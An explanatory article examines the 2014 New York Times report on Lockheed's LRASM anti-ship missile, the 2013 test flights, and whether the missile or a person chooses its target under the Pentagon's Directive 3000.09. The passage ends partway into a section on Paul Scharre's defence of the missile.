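# The 2014 New York Times report on Lockheed's anti-ship missile and who chooses its targets

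## What did the New York Times report in November 2014?

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is an American cruise missile for hitting warships from far away. It often comes up in the argument over autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person directing them, in large part because of one newspaper article. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), by the New York Times technology reporter John Markoff, appeared online on 11 November 2014 and on the paper's front page the next morning. It described a test flight off southern California the year before. A B-1 bomber launched the missile, and at first the pilots directed it. Halfway to its destination, it broke off communication with them. Then "the missile decided which of three ships to attack", dropped to just above the sea and struck a 260-foot freighter with nobody aboard.

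Lockheed Martin developed LRASM for the US Navy and Air Force under a contract that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded in 2009. The Navy wanted a successor to the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile in service since 1977, because the Harpoon has a short range and is unlikely to get past modern ship defences. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of its policy on autonomous weapons, gives the Harpoon a range of 67 nautical miles and LRASM a range of up to 500. Lockheed has claimed only that LRASM flies more than 200. Both figures for LRASM can be true, but the larger one may really be the range of the JASSM-ER, the missile from which Lockheed derived LRASM. The JASSM-ER's range is usually estimated at 500 nautical miles, and LRASM uses some of that missile's internal space for sensors.

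Even at the shorter range of 200 nautical miles, a missile flying a little under the speed of sound takes about 20 minutes to arrive, and in that time a warship making 30 knots can move 10 nautical miles from where it was last seen. At 500 nautical miles, the flight takes about 50 minutes and the ship can move 25 nautical miles. The enemy may also be jamming the radio link during the flight, so the designers gave the missile sensors and software to find a ship by itself.

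### Steering, recognising and choosing

"Decided" can cover several things a missile might do in those last minutes. It can steer itself, following a route and perhaps detouring around an enemy radar. It can recognise a target by comparing what its sensors pick up with a stored description and working out which of several ships fits. Or it can choose a target, determining that one ship should be attacked rather than the one beside it.

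Suppose a destroyer's crew launches a missile with instructions to sink one particular cruiser. The missile flies around a radar, finds four ships and identifies the cruiser, but the crew chose the target. If the crew instead launched the same missile into the same waters with instructions to sink any enemy warship, the missile would make part of that choice. The two flights could look identical to somebody watching from a boat, since in both the missile passes several ships and hits another. They differ in the instructions the missile carried at launch, which Markoff's account of the California test leaves out.

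Recognizing a target also becomes more like choosing one as the description gets looser. A missile sent after "a large warship" has much more to decide than one sent after "the cruiser we have been tracking since this morning." Much of the argument since has been about where to draw the line between recognition and choice.

### The argument of the article

Markoff used the test to introduce a broader claim that arms makers had begun to build weapons in which artificial intelligence, rather than a person's instruction, determines what to hit. Much of his evidence came from abroad, including Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile. By his account, it could tell tanks from cars and buses without help and hunt for targets inside an area its operators had marked out in advance. Its manufacturer was advertising a similar ability. According to Al Defaiya's *MBDA's Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple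 Attack Craft* (2013), a trade-press version of the company's announcement, one push of a button sent three Brimstones against five mock attack boats in May 2013, and each missile found its own boat. The selling point was that nobody had to "laboriously designate each target".

His other foreign examples were Israel's Harpy, which circles until an enemy radar switches on and then attacks it, and the Joint Strike Missile, which Norway planned to carry on its new fighter jets. Markoff described the Norwegian missile as able to hunt for and recognise a target without human intervention. Opponents had called it a killer robot.

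These weapons do different things. The people who launch a Harpy don't need to know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one, so the weapon itself does seem to choose the target. Scharre, who is no alarmist about LRASM, counts the Harpy as fully autonomous. Brimstone's operators, in the mode Markoff described, pick an area and leave the choice of individual vehicles to the missile. Whether the Joint Strike Missile chooses its target depends, as with LRASM, on what the crew specifies before launch, and the word "hunt" doesn't make that clear. Mentioning them all alongside the California test suggests that LRASM belongs with the Harpy, which is the question at issue.

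Steve Omohundro, a physicist who works on artificial intelligence, made the article's most sweeping claim. He told Markoff that "an autonomous weapons arms race is already taking place" and that such weapons respond faster and less predictably than people do. He gave his view of where the technology was heading but offered no evidence on how this missile finds its ship.

As an example of what can go wrong, Markoff cited a 1988 test in which a US Navy Harpoon without a warhead hit an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the test range, killing a crew member. Accounts from the time conflict over whether the ship had strayed. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), an F/A-18 launched the Harpoon from beyond sight of both its target ship and the freighter, the *Jagvivek*, which was about 80 miles northwest of the Hawaiian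 island of Kauai. The Navy said the *Jagvivek* had entered restricted waters, close enough to the missile's path for the missile "to guide on it instead of the original target". The captain said he was steering a course the missile range had given him, and that 40 minutes before the missile struck, the range had told him he was clear of the area.

The accident is a poor example of a machine choosing whom to attack. The Navy had chosen the target, but the Harpoon homed on another ship that came into its path, apparently because it couldn't tell the two apart. The accident could even be an argument for a missile with better sensors, which is roughly how LRASM's supporters would describe LRASM.

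Markoff attributed his claim about policy to scientists he did not name at that point. Since 2012 the Pentagon had required high-level approval for weapons able to kill without human oversight, and these scientists thought that fast-moving technology had already made the requirement obsolete. He pointed to better sensors, software that recognises patterns in images, and computing hardware cheap enough to throw away. He did not explain how these advances made the rule obsolete. The reasoning is probably that a rule based on whether a person selected the target will restrict less and less once missiles do most of the work of finding targets.

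### The Pentagon's reply and the people quoted

Markoff reported that the Pentagon replied that the missile was only semiautonomous and that humans were sufficiently represented in its targeting and killing decisions. Under the 2012 policy, Directive 3000.09, semiautonomous weapons are exempt from the special review. Markoff did not attribute the reply to a named official. DARPA and Lockheed declined to tell him how the missile selects targets because that information was classified, so his readers could not check the Pentagon's description.

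Mark Gubrud, a physicist and an early critic of autonomous weapons, had asked officials at a DARPA robotics event in December 2013 whether the missile counted as one. They did not answer, Gubrud (2015) recalled, and Markoff later obtained confirmation of how the Pentagon classified it. In Markoff's article, Gubrud argued that LRASM would be operating autonomously when it searched for an enemy fleet, and he called this "artificial intelligence outside human control". That remark is only about searching, so a person could still have picked the fleet, though Gubrud's fuller argument is that this would not be enough.

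Peter Asaro was more careful. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, including Gubrud, that wants restrictions on military robots. In a passage reposted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Asaro said his group cared about how a weapon's targets are determined and, more importantly, who determines them. He asked whether a human designates the targets or the systems are "automatically deciding what is a target", and did not claim to know the answer for LRASM. Scharre later organised his defence of the missile around almost the same question.

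Scharre, by then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Markoff that it was valid to ask whether the missile crossed the line that his own working group had drawn. He also thought smarter weapons were a good thing if they reduced civilian casualties. Markoff illustrated the point with a September 2011 attack in which British aircraft fired two dozen Brimstones at Libyan tanks that were shelling civilians and destroyed at least eight of the tanks at once. Scharre did not answer the question about LRASM until his later book, *Army of None*, in which he concluded that people choose its targets.

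Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, had called in 2013 for a moratorium on developing such weapons. He wanted countries with advanced arsenals to limit themselves to arms under "meaningful human control", similar to a commander's control over troops. A button for overriding the computer might not be enough. In May 2014 he had told the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, that there was interest among governments in keeping such control "over each attack". That standard would be hard to meet for a missile that flies its last stretch out of contact, unless a person's control before launch counts.

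### Geneva, and how the claim travelled

Markoff's article appeared in print on a Wednesday, the day before governments were due to meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. More than 80 countries had attended the treaty's first talks on autonomous weapons that May. In November, governments only had to decide whether to continue the talks in 2015. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection would have ended the discussion, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) pointed out on the eve of the decision.

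Despite the "stark divisions" noted in the Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014), the meeting agreed without objection on 14 November to hold a further round on 13–17 April 2015. Human Rights Watch, one of the leading campaigners for a ban, welcomed the decision in *UN killer robot talks go forward slowly* (2014) and called for more urgency. It also described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "have not yet been developed", so two days after the front-page story it was evidently not treating LRASM, or even the Harpy, as fully autonomous.

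Other writers were less cautious. Spaeth summarised the article for the magazine *The Week* that same week, in *The U.S. military is testing missiles that can steer themselves*. He wrote that the missiles could steer themselves "and choose their own targets", which presents the least disputed ability and the most disputed one as a package. He did report that US officials denied the missiles were autonomous weapons and that experts disagreed. He also described the Geneva meeting as determining whether to curb production, which went well beyond its agenda, and ended with a joke about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. By the summer of 2016, the American anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* was telling its readers in *Autonomy for robotic killers?* that Lockheed's missile "can pick its own target and destroy it independent of human minders".

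Scharre counts three Times articles that featured LRASM, starting with the 2014 one, and his endnotes show that Markoff wrote all three. The second, *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* (2016), appeared that February. It covered a report in which Scharre himself warned that autonomous weapons could prove uncontrollable in real conditions, through design failures or because an adversary hacks or deceives them. The third, *Arms Control Groups Urge Human Control of Robot Weaponry*, appeared in April 2016. Its title and date suggest that it covered the report on meaningful human control that Human Rights Watch (2016) and a Harvard Law School clinic issued as another week of talks opened in Geneva.

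Scharre's list leaves out an October 2016 New York Times article by Matthew Rosenberg and Markoff, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*. The reporters wrote that the Defense Department "has tested missiles that can decide what to attack". They named no missile in that sentence, but LRASM is the obvious candidate. Their wording left out the three ships and turned a description of one flight into a general statement about what American missiles can do. The New York Times (2023) used milder language in an article on autonomous weapons. It borrowed Scharre's term "limited autonomy" for missiles that refine their own path to a target, and applied it to the Harpoon as well.

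## Who chose the ship in the 2013 tests?

The three ships in Markoff's opening also appear in accounts of LRASM's first free flight, on 27 August 2013. The missile had to pick out one of the three, but a person had already decided which one.

### The flight of 27 August

A B-1 from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas released the missile over the Point Mugu Sea Range, off southern California. According to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), the missile followed a pre-planned route while an F/A-18 fighter trailed it. About halfway to its destination, it switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, unmanned 260-foot ship, and hit it at the intended spot with an inert warhead.

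DARPA mentioned only that one ship. The fullest account, in the trade publication Defense Media Network, describes three such ships in the test area, all moving. The testers had fitted them with radio emitters imitating those of enemy warships and stacked cargo containers on them to make them look like naval escorts. The containers may be why Markoff described the ship that the missile hit as a freighter. The missile flew the first half of the route on satellite and inertial navigation. It then picked up the signals of all three ships, identified its target and began its attack without further instruction. An infrared seeker guided the last stretch, and the missile struck within several feet of the programmed point, just under a simulated bridge.

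The same article quoted Arthur Mabbett, who managed the programme at DARPA. He said the test was meant to stress the sensors, and that the missile had detected all the targets and engaged only the one "we had told it to".

Mabbett had an interest in presenting the flight as a success. But he made the remark before the second test flight, so he wasn't answering Markoff, and the design of the test supports what he said. To find out whether a missile can tell ships apart, the testers have to decide beforehand which ship it should hit. If any of the three had counted as the correct target, hitting one would have shown very little about the sensors.

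StrategyPage's *A True Autonomous Hunter-Killer Missile* (2013) gives a different account, in which the missile flies a search pattern, looking for signs of "one of the target ships", and finds one. By that account, any of the three ships might have served as the target. But StrategyPage also called the ships destroyer-size, though an American destroyer is about twice as long as a 260-foot target ship. Mabbett was in a much better position to know what instructions the missile carried.

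So a human designated the ship. Mabbett's remark doesn't specify how the testers identified it for the missile. They could have loaded its expected radio signals, its shape, its rough position or some combination. The result doesn't show which they used. If each of the three ships carried a different emitter, "attack the ship with this radar" and "attack that particular ship" would have sent the missile to the same place. Against a real fleet with four ships carrying the same radar, the missile would have to choose one of the four under the first instruction.

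Mabbett also said that the missile could engage targets "without depending on lots of a priori knowledge", which a critic might well cite. He probably meant knowledge of where the ship is, since he then mentioned a reduced need for surveillance, but he didn't say so explicitly.

### Which flight did Markoff describe?

DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013) dates the second flight to 12 November. As in the first flight, a B-1 launched the missile off southern California, and the missile, carrying an inert warhead, hit a moving 260-foot ship. Lockheed Martin (2013) announced that this time the missile received targeting updates over a data link while it flew its planned route, then switched to autonomous guidance and identified the target with its own sensors. Lockheed Martin's (2013) September announcement of the first flight had mentioned the planned route but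 no updates.

Markoff's details don't easily fit either flight alone. His "bright fall day" suits November better than late August, and so do the pilots who at first directed the missile, although Lockheed did not say who sent the missile updates in that test. The three ships come from accounts of August, as does the switch at the halfway point, at least in what DARPA published. If he combined the two flights, that would explain all of these details, but so would a November flight against the same three target ships, and neither DARPA nor Lockheed gave the number of ships for November. No published source seems to settle whether Markoff was describing August, November or a mix of the two.

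Mabbett was speaking only about the August test. If Markoff had the November test in mind, Mabbett's statement answers the article a little less fully, because there is no equally direct statement about who picked the ship in November. But it would be odd for the testers to designate a ship in the first flight and leave the choice open in the second, when they were also sending the missile updates about its target.

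Markoff also wrote that the missile "severed communication with its operators". DARPA and Lockheed described only a change in how the missile guided itself. The communication link may have stopped working at that moment or stayed open but unused.

### How the missile finds its ship

The best official description came four years later from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In its fiscal 2017 report, DOT&E wrote that an aircraft launches LRASM "against a target ship" and gives it an initial cue. The missile flies towards the cue until its radio-frequency sensor identifies and locates the ship. It homes on the ship until its infrared seeker can detect and track the ship, and the seeker then guides the missile to a selected point on the hull or superstructure.

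BAE Systems makes the radio-frequency sensor. It is passive: it picks up ships' transmissions without sending out any of its own, so it doesn't reveal the missile. After the August flight, BAE Systems (2013) explained that the sensor detects targets among many other signals and calculates their precise locations for the missile's control unit. A radar's signal is a clue to the kind of ship carrying it, because different radars emit different signals. If a ship has switched off all its transmitters, the missile lacks that clue and would presumably have to rely more on its cue and on the infrared seeker, which compares the scene in front of it with stored information about the target.

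Two older missiles, the Harpoon and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, used only radar to find ships. Defense Media Network noted that more than once during the Cold War, an anti-ship missile missed its target or followed a decoy, then flew on and hit another vessel. The 1988 Harpoon strike on the *Jagvivek* was a similar error.

In principle, the missile would not need to identify the ship itself if the Navy tracked the ship and kept correcting the missile's course. That requires radar planes or satellites, and a working link to the missile. Among its reasons for the programme, DARPA said that these might be unavailable and that electronic warfare could interfere with network links and GPS.

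Without those corrections, the missile has to search an area of uncertainty, the stretch of sea in which the ship could be by the time the missile arrives. A fast warship can cover 10 nautical miles during a 20-minute flight, which gives a circle of about 310 square nautical miles. In 50 minutes it can cover 25 nautical miles, which gives a circle of nearly 2,000. The area grows with the square of the time, and an old or imprecise sighting at launch makes it larger still. A larger area may contain more ships for the missile to tell apart, including neutral ones.

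The Navy presents this as an advantage. NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and air-launched weapons, says on its page *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that the guidance software lets the missile use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets". Frank St. John, a Lockheed vice president, likewise said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anti-Ship JASSM Test* that the missile flies to a pre-set area and then looks for its specific target autonomously.

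### A type of ship or a single hull

In 2013 Defense Media Network reported that operators could fire LRASM into crowded waters and reliably hit "specific types of enemy shipping, potentially down to individual hull numbers". A hull number identifies a single ship, while a type can cover dozens, because navies build warships in classes of nearly identical vessels. The word "potentially" suggests that targets were ordinarily described by type and that the missile might pick out an individual hull under good conditions.

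Naming a type of ship is a much looser instruction, but how much choice it leaves to the missile also depends on what the crew knows about the area. If three destroyers of the chosen class are there, the missile selects which one to hit, and therefore which sailors die. But if the crew knows that only one is there, naming the class identifies it about as well as a hull number would.

This is a single trade report from before the missile entered service, so its wording is limited evidence. But the idea of stored descriptions has some official support. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry, *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, says the next version of the missile, C-3, will have an upgraded "threat target library". A library of enemy ships fits the idea of targeting by type, though it could also hold details of individual ships.

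The Pentagon does not seem to have published anything more exact about what a crew enters to designate a target. In its fiscal 2018 report, DOT&E still wrote of launching the missile "against a target ship". By fiscal 2020, it had dropped those words and wrote only that the missile, once launched, guides to an initial point and uses its sensors to locate and identify the target. The change may be only editorial. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022) puts the missile's classified performance information in a separate annex.

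### The missile in service

LRASM became operational on the Air Force's B-1 in December 2018 and on the Navy's F/A-18E/F jets in November 2019. DOT&E found that the testing behind those two decisions had "limited operational realism" and multiple hardware and software failures. The radio-frequency sensor, which identifies targets, was also difficult to model correctly in simulations. Simulations matter because a test range can't easily reproduce a crowded sea with an enemy jamming and firing back.

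The Navy put an improved version, LRASM 1.1, into service in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. In March 2024, F/A-18F jets fired four of them together at a moving target. But by the end of fiscal year 2024, all the tests at sea had taken place under benign conditions. DOT&E had too little data to judge how effective the missile would be in operation, and planned a classified report for 2025. Mabbett's statement that the missile hit the right one of three ships is good evidence of how it performed on a test range in 2013, but there is much less public evidence of how often it would find the right ship in a war.

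The C-3 version is also due to have a communication link that works beyond the line of sight. DOT&E did not say what the link is for, but if it lets a crew redirect the missile or call it off late in the flight, people could keep more control than they had in 2013. The Navy was aiming to have the C-3 in early service by the end of September 2026, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026).

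More aircraft have been getting the missile. In June 2026, the US Air Force revealed that its B-2 stealth bomber can use LRASM, after a live-fire exercise (D'Urso, 2026, *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX*). In September, the Australian air force declared an initial operational capability with the missile (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Long-range strike capabilities declared IOC*). Official images from Australia's live-fire tests include one of a P-8A patrol aircraft hitting a target ship with an LRASM (Satam, 2026, *Australia Achieves Initial Operational Capability With LRASM and JASSM-ER Missiles*). In October, Newdick (2026, *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*) reported that the B-52 was next, which would cover all three of the US Air Force's bomber types.

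The original plan was to buy 110 production missiles. By the end of 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense planned for 1,215, and in December 2026 the Navy received its 500th, according to *Τον 500ό αντιπλοϊκό πύραυλο μεγάλης εμβέλειας παρέλαβε το πολεμικό ναυτικό των ΗΠΑ* (Δημητράτος, 2026), on a Greek defence news site. Bahtic reported in November that production would grow significantly in 2026 and beyond (*BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM*, 2026). BAE had also upgraded the sensor's software without changing the hardware, so the missile's ability to recognise ships may improve without any visible change.

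There appears to be no public report of LRASM being fired in combat. The most likely occasion so far was Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, in which US forces destroyed 50 Iranian naval vessels in the first ten days. In TWZ's *U.S. Striking Iranian Navy Ships With Ballistic Missiles*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff credited "artillery, fighters, bombers, and sea-launched missiles". He did not name LRASM, but some of those fighters and bombers can carry it, so his list doesn't rule out its use.

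## Why did the Pentagon call the missile semi-autonomous?

Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A missile can fly out of contact, search a stretch of sea and find a ship by itself, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as a person chose the ship.

### The definitions

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. It covers guided munitions as well as armed vehicles and aircraft, so it clearly applies to LRASM. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", even if a person can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Target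 selection is the "determination that an individual target or a specific group of targets" should be attacked.

Under these rules, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones by priority, time its fire and home in on its targets, provided that a person keeps control over which targets to select.

The definition also covers missiles that lock on after launch, whose seeker (the homing sensor) finds the target only in flight. Crews must use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are ones a person selected. For example, they might fire at a ship with nothing else near it or have the seeker switch on late.

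Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". In his article, which Gulf News also ran as *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, Markoff mentioned arms-control specialists who found the word too vague.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor promises that a person will approve every attack, though many people have thought it does one or the other. Gubrud cited a Wired headline that said a human "will always decide when a robot kills you". Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that many people at the Pentagon also believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. He stresses that it does not require a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a person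 who approves each attack.

The human judgment can come earlier. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects Navy ships. If more missiles are coming in than a person can handle, the operator switches the gun to automatic, and it fires at them without further approval. Horowitz counts both the operator's decision to switch modes and the commander's decision to use the gun as human judgment.

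### What depended on the label

Under the 2012 rules, three officials had to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they had to make sure that commanders could exercise appropriate judgment, that the design limited the risk of attacks on the wrong target, and that lawyers had reviewed the weapon.

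Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt from this review. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, like the Phalanx, were also exempt as long as they didn't select people as targets. So were weapons such as jammers that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. LRASM is an offensive missile with a 1,000-pound warhead, so it could be exempt only as a semi-autonomous weapon.

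The label probably mattered most in early 2014. LRASM became a formal Navy programme that February, according to DARPA (2015), about nine months before Markoff's article. If the Pentagon had classed the missile as autonomous, the programme would presumably have needed the first approval around then. But it might not have waited long, because the deputy secretary of defense could waive everything except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need". In November 2013, Lockheed Martin had already described the missile as ready for the next phase of development "to satisfy an urgent operational need".

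Gubrud went a little too far when he wrote that the exemption in effect gives semi-autonomous weapons a green light for immediate development and use. They still need a legal review, trained operators and realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. The testing requirement matters for LRASM because DOT&E found that the tests before it entered service had limited operational realism.

Gubrud and Horowitz disagree about almost everything else here, but both regard the review's criteria as ordinary criteria that any weapon should meet. The main difference for an exempt weapon is that three senior officials don't have to personally approve it and attest that people have enough say in its attacks.

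### Applying the definitions to LRASM

LRASM easily meets most of the definition of an autonomous weapon. The crew activates the missile by launching it, and it can then complete an attack without further human intervention. The remaining question is whether it also selects its target.

Losing contact with the crew doesn't determine whether the missile is semi-autonomous. If the link to a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an uncrewed vehicle fails, the directive forbids the weapon to select and attack anything an operator had not already selected. This rule would make little sense if a choice made before the link failed no longer counted. LRASM's ability to detect and identify ships doesn't settle the question either, since semi-autonomous weapons may do both.

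The classification depends on whether the target was "selected by a human operator". By that test, LRASM is semi-autonomous when a crew sends it to attack a particular cruiser, but autonomous when they send it to attack any enemy warship it finds.

A person can also select a group of targets. If a crew picks out a flotilla of three ships and leaves the missile to select which one to hit, the missile would still seem to be semi-autonomous, because the crew has selected a specific target group. Markoff's sentence about a missile that decided which of three ships to attack could therefore be literally true of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon didn't need that argument for the August 2013 test, in which, according to the programme manager, people had specified which ship the missile should hit.

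LRASM fits less well in the category of missiles that lock on after launch. Crews firing such missiles are supposed to keep unselected targets out of the seeker's reach, but Lockheed Martin advertised in 2013 that LRASM could destroy "specific targets within a group of ships". The missile is meant to work even when its seeker can detect the wrong ships, and it relies on software to avoid hitting them. The more general wording about acquiring and identifying targets still allows the Pentagon to call LRASM semi-autonomous. The Pentagon probably relied on that wording, but it doesn't seem to have published its reasoning.

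The two definitions can also overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to attack only what a person selected. A missile that can pick out any enemy warship arguably meets both definitions if its crews have orders to fire it only at particular ships. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. No public evidence shows whether LRASM is one of them.

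### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon has explained very little in public. It seems not to have issued a separate rebuttal of Markoff's article, so its known reply is the one he printed, which was that the missile was only semiautonomous and that humans were sufficiently represented in its decisions.

A week after the article, Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, pointed readers to their Politico piece on how smart weapons differ from killer robots. Scharre had left the Pentagon by then, and this was not an official response.

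If the Pentagon was using its own definition, "only semiautonomous" means that a person selects the missile's target. Its claim that humans are sufficiently represented doesn't show this, because the Pentagon could say the same about an autonomous weapon. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to look for a target after launch and can't be called back. In his view, the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to launch provide the necessary human judgment. By that standard, people could be sufficiently represented in an LRASM attack even if the missile had picked the ship.

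### Lockheed's changing descriptions

Scharre reported in *Army of None* that Lockheed changed its online description of the missile after Markoff's article. Before November 2014, the company used the word "autonomous" both for LRASM itself and for one of its capabilities, and wrote that the missile cruised autonomously. Afterwards, Lockheed changed "autonomous" to "semiautonomous" in several places. By the time Scharre finished his book, the company had removed both words and wrote only of "precision routing and guidance" and "advanced guidance".

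Lockheed's press releases bear out the first stage. The company called LRASM "an autonomous, precision-guided anti-ship standoff missile" in September and November 2013, and Lockheed Martin (2014) used the same words in January. Mike Fleming, who managed Lockheed's air-launched programme, also described the goal as an autonomous weapon, according to *Lockheed Tests New Anti-Ship Missile* (2013).

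By February 2015, the word "autonomous" had been dropped from the missile's description. The trade site Army Recognition, reporting on another test that month, called LRASM "a precision-guided anti-ship standoff missile". Lockheed also reworded its account of the flight. In 2013 it wrote that the missile "transitioned to autonomous guidance" after its planned route. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Tactical Configuration Takes First Flight from USAF B-1B* (2017) uses an almost identical sentence, with "mid-course guidance" in place of "autonomous guidance".

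The description of the target also changed. Army Recognition's *LRASM*, an undated data sheet, was probably copied from Lockheed's old description, since it contains two of the phrases Scharre quotes from it. According to the data sheet, the missile can use rough information about a target's position to "locate, track and attack its target". According to Lockheed Martin's own *LRASM* page, as it stood in April 2026, the missile can "find and destroy its pre-defined target".

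The word "semi-autonomous" has since reappeared in descriptions of the missile. Lockheed's page describes it as "navigating semi-autonomously to the target", and NAVAIR credits it with "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms", where the old data sheet has "autonomous guidance algorithms" in nearly the same sentence. Both phrases use the word differently from the directive, which applies "semi-autonomous" to a whole weapon based on who selects the target, not on how the missile navigates. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to steer itself without a link to its crew, which is autonomous navigation in the everyday sense.

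Lockheed is not known to have changed how the missile works when it changed the wording. The timing fits Scharre's suggestion that the article prompted the change, though the Navy's takeover of the programme in 2014 might also have led Lockheed to adopt the Pentagon's vocabulary. Lockheed may have used "autonomous" as a selling point, meaning that the missile works when the enemy jams its links, and then realised that the word suggested a weapon needing special approval. That seems more likely than an attempt to hide something.

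Lockheed's 2013 label, "autonomous," and today's "semi-autonomous" are both poor evidence of whether the missile or a person picks the ship. "Pre-defined" is a bit more informative because it describes the target, but a crew could define either a single ship or a whole class of ships in advance.

### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons nearly word for word, as well as the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. It refers to an "operator" where the old text had "human operator", but it defines an operator as a person, so the change means little.

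The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. The additions include ethical principles for AI, as well as a flow chart and a working group to help determine whether a weapon needs the senior review. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs took over the chairman's role in that review. The exemptions now also cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Pentagon guidance must now require a written record of the decision that a weapon is exempt, ideally before development and again before fielding. Critics would find answers to many of their questions in such a record for LRASM, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish it.

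The most important addition for LRASM is a definition of "specific target group", which the 2012 text lacked. The term covers a "particular flotilla of enemy vessels" but not a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. A crew that told LRASM to attack any destroyer of a certain class would therefore not have selected a target as the directive defines it, and the missile would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

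That matters because the 2013 trade report said crews could fire LRASM at specific types of ship, and only "potentially" at individual hulls. But a crew may also track one particular destroyer and give the missile its class only so that it can recognise that ship, in which case the crew has still selected an individual target. The missile could carry the same information whether the crew has chosen a particular ship or only a type, and the difference lies in what the crew knows and intends.

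Another change makes the line less clear. Target selection used to mean the "determination" that a target should be attacked, and now means the "identification" of a target for engagement. LRASM's sensors identify ships. The drafters can't have meant that kind of identification, since the same glossary allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify potential targets, but the word was an odd choice when critics were already arguing that recognising a ship amounts to selecting it.

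The reissue also did not adopt "meaningful human control", the standard that Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want in law. Horowitz responds that the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. He has a point about consistency, since nobody can call back an ordinary shell either. But he is also admitting that the Pentagon's standard is less demanding than the campaigners'.

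### The directive since 2023

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in May 2025, when Horowitz wrote about it, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed no later update in March 2026. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

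It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Meanwhile, it is organising itself around such weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

There also seems to be no public record of any weapon going through the senior review under either version of the directive. The Pentagon may have reviewed some in secret, or programme managers may have kept their weapons semi-autonomous, as would be natural if they believed that autonomous ones were forbidden. There is no publicly known case of the Pentagon classifying an offensive missile as autonomous, so there is nothing to compare with its decision on LRASM.

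## Does Scharre's defence of the missile answer its critics?

The Pentagon hasn't published its reasons for calling LRASM semi-autonomous, so the fullest public case for the label is Paul Scharre's, in *Army of None*. Scharre, who led the drafting of the directive, argues that the missile has a lot of freedom in how it reaches and recognises a ship, but that a person decides which ship it attacks.

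Scharre makes a good case that crews can use LRASM against targets a person chose before launch. His evidence doesn't show that they can only use it that way, and Mark Gubrud, his most persistent critic, thinks a person's choice before launch isn't enough anyway.

### Lockheed's video

Scharre saw that Lockheed's phrase "predefined target" could mean either one particular ship or enemy ships in general, so he consulted a simulation video the company had posted online.

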